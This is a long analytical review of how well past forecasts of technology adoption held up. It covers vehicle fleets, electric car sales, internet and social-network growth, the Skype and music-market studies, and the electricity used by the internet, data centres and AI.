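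Dargay and colleagues forecast that China's fleet would grow from about 20 million vehicles in 2002 to 390 million in 2030. China's Ministry of Public Security counted 353 million at the end of 2024, 17 million more than a year earlier. If the fleet keeps growing by 17 million vehicles a year, it will pass 390 million early in 2027 and reach about 455 million by the end of 2030. The forecast would then be about 14% too low, which is a small error over 28 years in which the fleet would have grown more than twentyfold.

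The main advantage of a model based on income over a curve in time is that a planner can put in a different path for incomes and see the effect, but somebody has to forecast those incomes. A curve fitted only to China's own record up to 2002 would have given very little information about the ceiling on ownership, since fewer than 2% of people there had a vehicle.

### Electric cars

Most forecasts of electric cars are only a decade old, and some have been far too high and others far too low. McKerracher, who heads clean transport research at BloombergNEF, collected examples in *Wayward EV Sales Forecasts* (2025).

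| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, 2015 | 4.7 million battery cars on the road in 2040 | Passed in early 2020 |
| Ark Invest, an investment firm, 2015 | 17 million battery cars sold in 2022 | Under 8 million |
| CleanTechnica, a news site, conservative case | About 34 million electric cars sold in 2025 | About 22 million |
| Tony Seba, an author | All new vehicles electric by 2025 | About 25% |

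The outcomes for 2025 are McKerracher's estimates from the second half of that year and include plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol engine and a battery that drivers can charge. McKerracher suggests discarding extreme forecasts because they usually serve the forecaster's interests. OPEC's members sell oil, and Ark Invest was recommending shares in companies that make electric cars. BloombergNEF sells forecasts, so it also has an interest in how it describes its rivals' failures.

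Zero Carbon Analytics' *OPEC's flawed forecasts underestimate 8 years of EV growth* (2023) compared successive forecasts of the world's electric fleet in 2022 with the actual number. OPEC's 2021 forecast was 49% too low, although it was made only a year ahead. The fleet was growing by about 50% a year, so repeating the previous year's figure would have given a forecast about a third too low, a smaller error than OPEC's. The IEA's 2021 forecast was 9% too low, though its 2016 forecast was off by 67%. Organisations start from slightly different counts of the existing fleet, which probably explains a little of OPEC's error but not most of it.

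Many of the forecasts that were too high extrapolated from a few years of exceptional growth. Electric car sales rose quickly during the pandemic because of subsidies, low interest rates and new models, and European sales jumped in 2020 and 2021 as limits on carbon emissions tightened. These limits tighten only every five years, so anyone who knew the timetable could have expected sales growth to slow between 2022 and 2024, as it did.

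A simple calculation shows how much the choice of curve matters. Electric cars rose from 2.6% of global sales in 2019 to about 18% in 2023. Extending this growth by two years gives:

- 47% in 2025 with an exponential curve;
- 39% with a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 100%;
- 26% with a straight line.

The actual figure was about 25%. The straight line did well here, as it did for Austin's solar panels, but both results were partly luck. It would have missed if 2025 had brought another round of European limits as strict as the last, or if China's market had stalled. Even so, the logistic curve did poorly although almost nobody disputes its ceiling of 100%, so its error came from the growth rate. An S-curve fitted to a boom extends the boom until it nears the ceiling, and this forecast began far below it, at 18%.

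American forecasts from the same period, by contrast, were mostly too low. *Electric vehicle sales are going further, faster than experts predicted* (2024), by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an environmental group, covers 35 forecasts, nearly all from 2019 to 2022. Actual sales in 2023, about 1.4 million or 9.1% of the market, exceeded more than 85% of the forecasts. Among forecasts that gave a figure for 2023 itself, sales exceeded 95%. For the others, EDF drew a straight line between earlier and later years, which probably makes those forecasts look higher than they were.

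The 35 forecasts come from only 13 organisations, which read one another's work and often revise the same model each year, so they count as far fewer than 35 independent tests. Most also predate the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which renewed and widened the federal credit for buyers of electric cars. EDF chose 2023 as the test year, when that support was new. The same forecasters' figures for 2030 could easily prove too high.

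BloombergNEF has itself erred in both directions. Its early outlooks assumed that Chinese demand would depend on government policy until 2025, but ordinary consumer demand took over around 2022. In the United States, battery prices fell faster than its analysts expected, yet sales outside California grew more slowly because buyers wanted a range of 300 miles or more. A pickup truck needs a very large battery to go that far, which keeps it expensive. *Projecting Vehicle Sales* (O'Rear, Movalia and colleagues, 2023) describes BloombergNEF's method as a version of the Bass model that also accounts for the cost of owning each kind of car. The American forecast went wrong mainly because the analysts misjudged what buyers would regard as an adequate car, not because of the cost calculation.

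O'Rear and colleagues also report an early Bass-type forecast of American sales of plug-in hybrids. McManus and Senter made it in 2009 using several models, before any carmaker sold these cars there in large numbers, and projected a peak of 350,000 a year after seven to eight years. The first mass-market model went on sale at the end of 2010, so the peak was due around 2018. EDF's figures imply that Americans bought only about 315,000 plug-in cars of all kinds in 2019, and well under half of them were hybrids. Sales of plug-in hybrids had reached about 290,000 by 2023, so the forecast, like Tanner's, was reasonable about the size of sales but wrong about the date.

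### Adapting the wind and solar method

Julia Klaben, a master's student at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tested whether PROLONG would also work for a technology at this early stage. In *EV growth in the EU* (2026), she forecast the electric share of all cars on the road in the European Union, which was under 4% in 2024. This share changes much more slowly than the electric share of sales, because people keep cars for many years.

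The adapted method, Prolong-EV, trains its random forest on simulated versions of the EU, each with 27 countries, instead of simulated worlds. In every country, electric cars take off at a share of 1% and grow towards a ceiling of 100%, because EU law aims for a fleet without emissions. Growth can come in up to three pulses, with pauses between them.

Klaben compared this with a simpler method, which gives each country a single logistic curve with the same ceiling and draws the curve's growth constant at random from a range based on the national records. Klaben made two forecasts with each method, one using data up to 2020 and the other using data up to 2024.

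| Method | Data up to | Share in 2030 | Share in 2035 | Share in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curves | 2020 | 35% | 66% | 86% |
| Logistic curves | 2024 | 22% | 53% | 78% |
| Prolong-EV | 2020 | 22% | 38% | 56% |
| Prolong-EV | 2024 | 23% | 43% | 61% |

Adding four more years of data lowered the logistic forecast for 2030 by more than a third but hardly changed Prolong-EV's, because the two models handle pauses in growth differently. European growth slowed in 2024. A single S-curve can only fit this as a permanent slowdown, whereas Prolong-EV allowed for interruptions from the start.

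A stable forecast can still be wrong, and these forecasts can be checked only against the years 2021 to 2024. Starting from 2020, Prolong-EV forecast on average that about 5.0% of cars would be electric in 2024. The actual share was 3.8%, so the forecast was 31% too high. In all four years, the actual share fell within the range to which Prolong-EV gave a 50% chance, while it fell outside the logistic curves' equivalent range in 2024. But Prolong-EV's range for 2024 was 2.7 percentage points wide, which is large compared with a share of 3.8%. The 2020 version also used most of the settings that Klaben had chosen for 2024, including the pauses, so the test relied on information that was not available in 2020.

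Klaben's other tests show where the method is weakest. On simulated histories, ranges meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time did so in about 90% of cases for one group of simulated worlds but only 36% for another. Forecasts of mobile phone subscriptions from 1997 levelled off wherever the modeller had set the ceiling, while assumptions about growth rates mattered much less. Prolong-EV's forecast for the 2050s, in which the EU misses its target of an emission-free fleet by 2050, therefore depends on an assumption that the data cannot yet test. In 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening the rule behind that assumption, requiring emissions from new cars to fall by 90% by 2035 instead of 100%.

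### Models of individual buyers

Prolong-EV contains no buyers. The most common way to include them is a choice model, which O'Rear and colleagues explain in detail. As in the Austin solar model, each buyer scores the options, here on price, running costs, range and other features, with a random element added. In the simplest version, with one electric and one petrol car, the electric share of sales is:

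share = e^(U₁) / (e^(U₁) + e^(U₂))

U₁ and U₂ are the average scores of the electric and the petrol car. If the two scores are equal, the share is 50%. Modellers estimate the weight of each feature from past sales or, where there are few sales, from surveys. Surveys can bias the result because people may say they would spend more than they actually do.

An agent-based model also represents how buyers influence one another. Klaben cites a review by Maybury and colleagues, who found that choice models and agent-based models were the two most common techniques in 53 articles on electric car adoption. Only eleven of the articles set out to predict adoption or demand, while 22 studied what influences it. Klaben also describes two agent-based models that do not directly project sales. Silvia and Krause used theirs to compare policies, and Zhuge and colleagues used theirs to study costs.

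An early American example is the agent-based model of plug-in hybrid buyers that Margaret Eppstein and three co-authors published in 2011. Its simulated drivers live in particular places, pay attention to the media and to people like themselves, and consider a plug-in hybrid only once enough others have bought one. The researchers varied petrol prices, rebates, battery range and how accurately drivers estimate fuel costs. They concluded that telling buyers each car's lifetime fuel cost could raise sales considerably. They presented the model as a way to explore how such influences combine, not as a forecast for particular years, so it cannot be tested against later sales figures.

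The agent-based models therefore have no forecasting record to compare with those of OPEC, the IEA or BloombergNEF. Zhang and Vorobeychik found the same shortage of tests in their wider review of agent-based models. Testing is harder for cars than for rooftop solar, because no rebate office records every household's choice along with the cars that household considered and rejected.

### The end of the American tax credit

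The United States ended its federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of new electric cars on 30 September 2025. Congress had passed the law in July, so buyers had about three months' warning. The market research company Cox Automotive counted sales of roughly 300,000 battery-electric cars a quarter in the first half of the year, about 440,000 from July to September and about 235,000 from October to December.

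Extending the level of the first half would have given a forecast 32% too low for the third quarter and 28% too high for the fourth, but only 11% too low for the two quarters together, because the errors largely cancel. Treating the third quarter as the new trend would have been worse, giving a forecast 87% too high for the fourth. Fitting a curve to the data doesn't show whether a rise is a temporary rush or lasting growth.

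A choice model could have predicted a fall, but the size of the predicted fall depends on how much weight buyers give to price. If the electric share of sales is 10% and every buyer loses the full $7,500 credit, the share falls to 7.1% when each $1,000 lowers the electric car's score by 0.05, and to 5.0% when each $1,000 lowers it by 0.1. Studies of earlier subsidies can narrow that range. The modeller also has to estimate how many buyers had qualified for the credit and how far carmakers would cut prices to make up for its loss, because neither is part of the buyer's decision.

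The standard choice model would still have missed the rush, because its buyers compare the cars on sale today and don't consider when to buy. Buyers who look ahead, like the households in the Austin solar model, would have hurried. A forecaster could have predicted a rush from precedent, since American hybrid buyers also hurried to buy before an earlier credit shrank. The size of the rush is harder to predict, but it would have been more useful to a carmaker deciding how many cars to build for September.

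Fourth-quarter sales do not show the lasting effect of losing the credit. Third-quarter sales were about 140,000 above the earlier level. If all of these extra buyers had otherwise bought in the fourth quarter, sales in that quarter would have dropped to about 160,000, even if losing the credit had deterred nobody. They fell only to 235,000. Some of the extra buyers must therefore have moved their purchases forward from 2026 or later, or bought an electric car only because the credit was about to end. A household model could separate these groups, but checking the split would require sales data from well into 2026 or data on individual buyers.

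None of these methods could have predicted that Congress would end the credit. In the 2024 edition of the IEA's scenarios, electric cars made up more than half of American car sales in 2030. In the IEA's *Outlook for electric mobility* (2025), which uses policies up to February 2025, the figure is about 20%. Buyers, batteries and roads had changed little in a year, but the agency had taken account of a presidential order of 20 January to withdraw support for electric cars, and of a bill to repeal the credit that was still before the Senate. The gap of 30 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the American forecast had depended on policy.

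## Forecasts of internet use and online social networks

Forecasters have fitted curves to the internet's growth since the 1990s, and most of their target dates have passed. Some early forecasts were far too low. In one from 1995, kept in an archive at Elon University, the consultancy Forrester Research expected 34.9 million users by 1998. The writer Evan Schwartz later listed this forecast among the worst predictions about the internet.

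Forecasters also had to choose what to count. One later forecast counted machines, another counted people and a third counted Google searches. In each case, the choice affected the result as much as the curve did.

### Machines on the network

In 1998 Arun Rai, T. Ravichandran and Subhashish Samaddar compared how well exponential, logistic and Gompertz curves fitted the number of internet hosts (machines with an internet address) up to January 1994. The exponential curve fitted best, so the data showed no sign of growth levelling off. The researchers warned that this curve would eventually overestimate growth because it has no upper limit.

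An extrapolation of the number of internet hosts from January 1994 would have taken several years to go badly wrong. The number had grown 11-fold in the previous four years, to 2.2 million, or about 83% a year. Extending that rate gives 153 million hosts for January 2001, 39% above the actual 109.6 million, and 1.7 billion for January 2005, more than five times the actual number.

Samaddar, Nargundkar and Chatterjee (2002), in *E-Market Infrastructure Planning and Internet Growth*, fitted the three curves again to 70 quarters of data ending in early 1999 and held out the next eight quarters to test the forecasts. The last row of the table is a simple benchmark that assumes growth continued at 46% a year, the rate in the final year before the test.

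| Curve | Variation explained, to early 1999 | Ceiling | Hosts in early 2001 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual count | – | – | 109.6 million | – |
| Gompertz | 99.8% | 2.6 billion | 99 million | −10% |
| Logistic | 99.8% | 101 million | 76 million | −30% |
| Exponential | 88.9% | None | 411 million | +275% |
| Last year's growth rate | – | None | 92 million | −16% |

The Gompertz and logistic curves fitted the past equally well, but one predicted a ceiling 26 times as high as the other's. The number of hosts had passed the lower ceiling by early 2001. The exponential curve did so badly partly because of the researchers' formula. Its growing part starts at one host and has to reach tens of millions within 70 quarters, which requires growth of 29% a quarter, but by the end of that period the number of hosts was growing by about 10% a quarter.

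With its published parameters, the Gompertz curve forecast the number of internet hosts to within 10% each January from 2002 to 2005. For January 2005 it gave 314 million hosts, and InternetNews' *The Ever-Expanding Web* reported 317.6 million. But for January 2019 it gave 1.64 billion, 62% above the 1.01 billion in Statista's *Number of worldwide internet hosts in the domain name system* (2019).

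Some of that gap comes from the count itself. Internet Systems Consortium's *Internet Domain Survey* ended after the January 2019 count because it covered only IPv4, the older type of internet address, and the organisation thought the results were increasingly misleading. Many phones and computers also share a single address. The count therefore stopped tracking the size of the internet before anyone could check the ceiling of 2.6 billion.

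### People online

In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005), a physicist who has long used logistic curves in forecasting, applied the idea of natural growth under competition to the share of people online. He found that growth was slowing everywhere, at 68% of the population in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world. He concluded that "the boom years of Internet explosion are over" and that significant growth in the rest of the world was a couple of decades away.

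Those decades have passed, and most of the internet's growth happened during them. Modis's percentages imply about 1 billion users in 2005. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, now counts 6.3 billion, or 76% of the world's population (ITU, 2026). Even if every American and European is online, at least 70% of people elsewhere must be too. The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Even 32% is four times the level at which Modis saw growth slowing.

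The main reason is that people no longer need a computer and a fixed line to get online. ITU reports that 84% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone and that 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income in the median country, about half as much as a fixed connection.

A curve fitted to internet use over fixed lines could not have allowed for the spread of mobile access. Suppose that 10% of a country's people can afford a computer and a fixed line, while 70% could afford a phone with a data plan if one were on sale. Before such phones arrive, uptake follows an S-curve towards 10%, and more data from those years only makes the forecaster more confident of the wrong ceiling. The 70% depends on the price of a product that doesn't yet exist and on how many people could pay it.

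Forecasters knew that mobile devices were coming. Samaddar and colleagues wrote in 2002 that hand-held devices and tiny embedded computers could cause an explosion in the number of hosts, but their formula had no term for either. A model of households with different incomes could have included a cheaper way to get online, but only if somebody had forecast smartphone prices several years before the first iPhone.

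In 2005, a forecaster could have obtained a better ceiling without modelling households, by assuming that the rest of the world would eventually follow the United States. This assumption gives 68%, fairly close to today's figure, but no date for reaching it. PROLONG, a method for forecasting wind and solar power that did well in its hindcast of mobile phones, also uses data from early starters.

Extrapolation worked better once the historical data included mobile access. *Are We Losing Momentum?*, published in Communications of the ACM, applied standard time-series methods to data up to 2018, when about half the world was online, and forecast 70% for 2025. ITU's revised estimate for that year is 74%. The article also considered a pessimistic case in which growth in low-income countries would slow when as few as 13% of people were online. ITU now reports 32% for those countries.

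Estimates of internet use in poor countries are uncertain. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put low-income countries at 23%, and the estimate a year later was nine percentage points higher. That rise is probably due more to revised estimates than to new users, so a forecast for these countries could look accurate one year and poor the next. Researchers still forecast internet use with logistic curves, as Asgari, Amoah and Majumdar (2026) did for 15 countries in *Diffusion of the Internet and Digital Divide in Post-Soviet Countries*.

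### Facebook as an epidemic

A curve for a single online service has a further difficulty, because people can leave. Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, borrowed equations from the study of disease to allow for this. They divided a fixed population, N, into people who might join a network (S), current users (I) and people who have left or refuse to join (R). In the standard epidemic model, patients recover at a constant rate. Cannarella and Spechler assumed instead that leaving is contagious, so users quit through contact with people who have already quit:

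joining per week = β × S × I / N

leaving per week = ν × I × R / N

Here β and ν set how fast people join and leave the network. Because user numbers were hard to obtain, the two Princeton researchers used the weekly number of Google searches for a network's name instead. They first fitted the model to searches for MySpace, a social network that peaked around 2008 and had collapsed by 2011. The model's squared error was about 75% lower than that of the standard epidemic model.

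They then fitted it to searches for Facebook, which had begun to fall in 2013. The best-fitting curve dropped to 20% of its peak around the end of 2014. Curves that fitted almost as well reached that level between July 2014 and February 2016, and the paper's conclusion extends the range to 2017.

Facebook instead grew from 1.23 billion monthly users at the end of 2013 to 2.13 billion at the end of 2017. A forecast of no change would have been 42% too low, and a forecast of a fall to a fifth of the 2013 level, about 250 million users, would have been 88% too low.

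Facebook's data scientists replied within days with a parody called *Debunking Princeton*. They applied similar reasoning to Princeton's online popularity and predicted that the university would lose half its students by 2018 and all of them by 2021. They also predicted from falling searches for "air" that the world would run out of it by 2060.

The parody targeted the choice of data, which was a serious weakness. People who open an app on their phone don't need to search for its name, and about three-quarters of Facebook's monthly users were already using it on phones by the end of 2013. Searches could therefore fall while use rose. Cannarella and Spechler also multiplied all the Facebook search data after early October 2012 by 0.804, because searches had jumped by about 20% within a week and they attributed this to a change at Google. The forecast of decline came entirely from the data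 after 2012.

Even with perfect data, fitting the model could not test whether Facebook will collapse. If R is above zero at the start, it can only grow, so every network in the model eventually declines, as Cannarella and Spechler acknowledge. The fit can only suggest when the collapse would happen.

The date of the collapse was also poorly determined. In the best fit, ν is about 0.05 a week, so once nearly everyone in the market is a user, the number of people who have left doubles every 14 weeks. The date therefore depends on how many had left at the start, which was about two per million in the best fit. The curves with the earliest and latest collapses started with numbers that differ by a factor of nearly 400,000, although each had a squared error only about 15% above that of the best fit.

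The MySpace result did not test how well the model forecasts, because Cannarella and Spechler fitted it to the whole rise and fall at once instead of fitting it to data up to near the peak and predicting the rest. They also chose a network they knew had collapsed. To find out how often the model wrongly predicts a collapse, they would have needed to try it on networks that survived a dip.

### Simulating Skype's users

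*Complex contagion process in spreading of online innovation* (Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2014) uses records of individual users of Skype, the internet calling service. Such records allow a direct check of how people join and leave. They cover every registration from September 2003 to March 2011 and list users' contacts.

The researchers found that people with no contacts on Skype joined at a roughly constant rate after an initial period. The chance of joining under the influence of contacts rose in proportion to the share of contacts who already used Skype. To estimate this influence, the researchers shuffled everyone's joining dates at random and measured how much of the pattern disappeared. They caution that the estimate may still include friends who joined because they had similar tastes.

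Users left Skype at a constant rate, whatever their contacts did, whereas Cannarella and Spechler assumed that leaving a social network is contagious. A calling service may differ from a social network in this respect, but the Skype finding was a reason to doubt that leaving is always contagious.

Karsai and colleagues built these findings into an agent-based model. An agent's chance of joining in each period is:

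p_a + p_p × (1 − p_a) × n

Here p_a is the constant pull, p_p is the strength of peer pressure, and n is the share of the agent's contacts who have joined. Agents can also leave, permanently or with the possibility of returning. If agents couldn't leave, the model would be almost the same as the Bass model, except that peer pressure depends on the agent's contacts instead of the whole market.

For a large population, the model reduces to a few equations, much as the agent-based version of the Bass model does. The simulation gave similar joining and leaving rates on the real network of Swiss users and on an artificial network of the same size, and both sets of rates were close to those from the equations. The real network slowed the spread only slightly.

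Karsai and colleagues fitted three parameters to five years of data in each of 34 countries and forecast the next year and a half. In the last six months of the forecast period, the predicted rates of joining and leaving were close to the actual ones across countries.

The test was not fully out-of-sample, because it used the average number of contacts in the network and the number of internet users from the end of the whole period. Using the final number of contacts probably made little difference, since the equations barely depend on that number once it is large. A bigger weakness is that the researchers compared their forecasts with the outcome but not with a Bass curve or a forecast that simply repeated the latest rates.

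A second study, *Local cascades induced global contagion* (Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2016), examined individual differences in more detail but made no forecasts. It followed purchases of Skype's paid calling credit for 89 months on a network of 510 million registered users. In its model, each user buys credit after a certain share of that user's contacts have done so, and this threshold averaged 19% among actual buyers. A small number of people also buy unprompted each month.

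With these settings alone, purchases spread through the simulated network far too fast. In reality, fewer than 6% of active users bought credit in seven years. The researchers therefore added people who never buy and adjusted their number until the largest connected group of buyers in the simulation was as big as the real one. The sizes matched when 73% of users were people who never buy.

The model then matched features of the data that the researchers had not adjusted the 73% to fit, such as the fastest yearly growth and the length of the chains in which one purchase prompted another. These matches support the model's explanation of the past, but they don't show that it can forecast, because they concern the same users over the same years.

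The 73% acts as a ceiling on adoption. It implies that 27% of users would eventually buy credit, more than four times the share that had done so. Nobody can observe the threshold of a person who has never bought, so some of the 73% may have had very high thresholds or been waiting for a lower price. Later data cannot settle this, because Microsoft closed Skype in 2025.

No study has fairly compared the two methods on internet data. The Skype records would have allowed such a comparison, since the researchers could have fitted a Bass curve to the same five years in each of the 34 countries.

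### Identical markets with different winners

How many people will use a kind of product is often easier to forecast than which product they will choose. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) showed why with a website where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands.

The researchers randomly assigned participants either to a group that saw only the names of the songs and bands or to one of eight separate "worlds". Participants in a world also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds offered the same songs, started with no downloads and drew on the same pool of people, so any difference in which songs became most popular came from chance and from participants' influence on one another.

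The first group's choices measured each song's quality without social influence. In the worlds with visible download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less so, and the winners differed from world to world. Both effects grew when the website listed the songs in order of downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that any other result was possible. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times* that a song ranked 26th for quality came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five.

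Two follow-up studies support the result. Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the experiment with a quite different group of participants and obtained similar results. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking in an experiment with 12,207 participants. The false popularity became real for most songs, but the very best songs recovered over time.

If two identical apps start with one user each, and every newcomer picks one with a probability equal to its current share of users, the first app's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Even a simulation with every user's decision rule correct could give only that range before launch. Once there are 100 users, split 60 to 40, the leader has about a two-thirds chance of finishing with between 55% and 65% of users.

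An agent-based model is still useful here because it can estimate how wide the range of outcomes is, whereas a single fitted curve gives only one path. But checking that range requires many comparable launches, and there is only one history of social networks. The music market also differs from social networks in ways that could push the result in either direction. For example, a song doesn't become more useful when other people download it, but a social network is worth little without one's friends, so an early lead should be a greater advantage for a social network.

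MySpace was once far larger than Facebook, but Facebook overtook it in worldwide traffic around April 2008. In the calculation with two apps, a leader that far ahead would almost certainly have stayed ahead, because newcomers look only at the number of users and nobody switches. To predict the change, a model would have needed to represent why MySpace's users left and what Facebook offered them.

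## Forecasts of the electricity used by the internet and AI

Nobody meters the internet's total electricity use. Researchers estimate it from the equipment they think is running, so a forecast can be wrong about current use as well as future use.

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* magazine that the internet used about 8% of American electricity, and all computers about 13%. They expected that within a decade "half of the electric grid will be powering the digital-Internet economy". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article along with emails in which Lovins, an energy researcher, disputed it. Lovins pointed out that Mills was science adviser to a group with ties to the coal industry, which would have gained from such growth.

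The forecast was far too high. By 2010 data centres, the buildings that house the internet's servers, used about 2% of American electricity, according to NASEO (2026), an association of state energy officials. That figure excludes the personal computers and telephone networks that Huber and Mills also counted, but those would have had to use 24 times as much electricity as the data centres for the total to reach 50%.

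### An inflated starting point

Mills had estimated the 8% figure for the internet by multiplying the number of machines of each kind by their power and hours of use. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), an American government research centre, checked the estimate item by item. The table gives their results in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, from *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999).

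| Equipment | Mills | Berkeley Lab | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computers at major internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts each with cooling, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Fewer machines, at 300 watts instead of 1,500 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Measured electricity per minute of calls |
| PCs in offices and homes | 75 | 12.2 | 200 watts each instead of 1,000, and fewer hours |
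| Routers, which direct traffic between networks | 24 | 5.2 | 50 to 300 watts instead of 1,000 |
| Making the equipment | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kilowatt-hours per PC instead of 1,500 |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

Mills had estimated the number of servers from a count of websites, although one computer can host hundreds of sites. Mills defended the approach before Congress as a rough approximation, like estimating the crowd in a stadium from the hot dogs sold. Such estimates can work when overestimates and underestimates offset each other, but the corrections to Mills's figures all went in the same direction.

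Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, then estimated the electricity used by all office, telephone and network equipment. The total, including the electricity needed to make the equipment, was about 3.2% of American electricity use, a quarter of Mills's 13%. As a simpler check, Koomey also cited electricity sales, which had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by only 2.1% a year since then, although the internet had spread and the economy had grown faster. If computers had been adding as much demand as Mills thought, sales growth should have sped up.

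### Multiplying growth by a fixed energy use

Computers' share of electricity use would have to grow by about 14% a year to go from 13% to 50% in ten years. The same growth from 3.2% leads to about 12%, so the wrong starting point alone made the forecast four times too high, and the growth rate was also wrong.

One comparison in the *Forbes* article shows the reasoning behind its growth forecast, for which it gives no formula. Huber and Mills estimated that 100 million devices on the internet used 290 TWh, or 2,900 kilowatt-hours each. They wrote that a billion PCs online would need as much electricity as the United States produced. At that rate, a billion PCs would use 2,900 TWh, about 80% of the American total at the time. The comparison therefore holds only if new devices use at least as much electricity as old ones.

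The same reasoning fails for traffic, which Huber and Mills said was doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold each year. If the electricity needed per megabyte had stayed the same, the internet would have gone from using 8% of American electricity to using all of it in 11 months.

Electricity use is the amount of computing multiplied by the electricity used per unit of computing. A forecaster who extends the growth in computing but keeps the electricity per unit at today's level will predict far too much whenever equipment is quickly becoming more efficient. Huber and Mills knew about these improvements, and mentioned a new router that carried 16 times as much data as its predecessor on the same power, but they expected growth in use to outpace such gains.

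Koomey found a counterexample at a telephone company's office in California, where the manager said that data traffic was doubling or quadrupling every year but electricity use had not grown in five years. This shows that electricity use need not rise with data traffic, though one office is weak evidence about the whole country.

### Counting servers, storage and cooling

Forecasts based on traffic kept appearing. According to one headline, quoted in an IEA commentary, a "tsunami of data" could consume a fifth of the world's electricity by 2025. *Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) puts the actual share that year at slightly more than 1.5%.

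Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, criticised such extrapolations and instead estimated total electricity use by counting the servers, storage devices and cooling systems in each type of data centre and region of the world. Koomey, a co-author, summarises their results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). They estimated that data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of only 6%.

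The table shows the electricity use a forecaster in 2010 would have predicted for 2018 if they had assumed it would grow at the same rate as some other quantity and had known that rate exactly.

| Quantity | Growth, 2010 to 2018 | Predicted electricity use in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Data stored | 26 times | 5,040 TWh |
| Internet traffic | 11 times | 2,130 TWh |
| Computing tasks | 6.5 times | 1,260 TWh |
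| Physical servers | 1.3 times | 250 TWh |
| Actual electricity use | 1.06 times | 205 TWh |

The number of servers gives the closest prediction because servers draw the power. Operators learned to run many tasks on one server, so the number of servers per task fell to a fifth. Each terabyte of storage also needed only about a tenth as much electricity. Cooling and other overheads shrank too, as measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers. Average PUE fell by 25%.

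The study is an equipment inventory, not an agent-based model. Detail helped because the parts changed at very different speeds, which a single figure for electricity per megabyte does not show. Researchers can also check the number and power of servers against sales records and measurements. Green and Armstrong recommend splitting a problem into parts under similar conditions. Detail alone was not enough, since Mills had also used an inventory.

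The study by Masanet and colleagues mostly reconstructed past electricity use, and its outlook was more cautious than its reputation suggests. They concluded that the available efficiency gains could keep electricity use roughly flat while computing doubled once more, if industry and governments kept pursuing them. Computing had been doubling about every three years, so this outlook ran to about 2021. In Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020), Masanet also warned that the remaining gains would last only several more years.

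Data centres' electricity use then rose quickly. The IEA estimates it at about 415 TWh in 2024, twice the 2018 figure, and the agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025. Berkeley Lab did not foresee this rise in the United States. In its 2016 report, the lab projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, hardly more than in 2014, but its 2024 report put their use at 176 TWh in 2023. Arman Shehabi, who led the 2024 report and co-wrote the study with Masanet, told the lab that the industry had changed greatly since 2016. An inventory made in 2016 could not include the AI servers that companies would order years later, much as a curve fitted to fixed-line internet use could not allow for smartphones.

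### When computing grows faster than efficiency

The growth of electricity use depends on a race between computing and efficiency:

yearly growth in electricity use = (1 + growth in computing) / (1 + growth in efficiency) − 1

Efficiency here means the computing done per kilowatt-hour. The table applies the formula to the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025. The top row continues the rates of 2010 to 2018, and the other rows use 50% annual growth in computing.

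| Growth in computing | Growth in efficiency | Growth in electricity use | Electricity use after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 25% | 0.7% | 500 TWh |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 990 TWh |
| 50% | 15% | 30% | 1,830 TWh |
| 50% | None | 50% | 3,680 TWh |

If efficiency gains fall from 30% to 15% a year, the annual growth rate of electricity use doubles, and over five years use rises by about 1,350 TWh instead of 500 TWh. The bottom row is again based on the mistaken assumption that electricity per unit is fixed.

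Small errors in either growth rate can greatly change the forecast. Electricity use stayed nearly flat from 2010 to 2018 because computing and efficiency both grew quickly, at almost the same rate. A forecaster who had expected computing to grow 31% a year and efficiency 20%, each about five percentage points off, would have predicted that electricity use would double.

Some of the efficiency gains of the 2010s cannot happen again. PUE cannot fall below 1, and the IEA reports that the best large data centres achieve 1.1 to 1.2, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 in older ones. Moving a task from a data centre with a PUE of 1.6 to one with 1.2 saves a quarter of the electricity, but only once. The performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by 30% to 40% a year over the past decade, but these gains are gradually slowing.

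Software has improved much faster. The IEA estimates that the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google estimated that the median text query to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, down 33-fold in twelve months. Even at 1 watt-hour each, ten billion queries a day would use about 3.65 TWh a year, less than 1% of the electricity data centres use.

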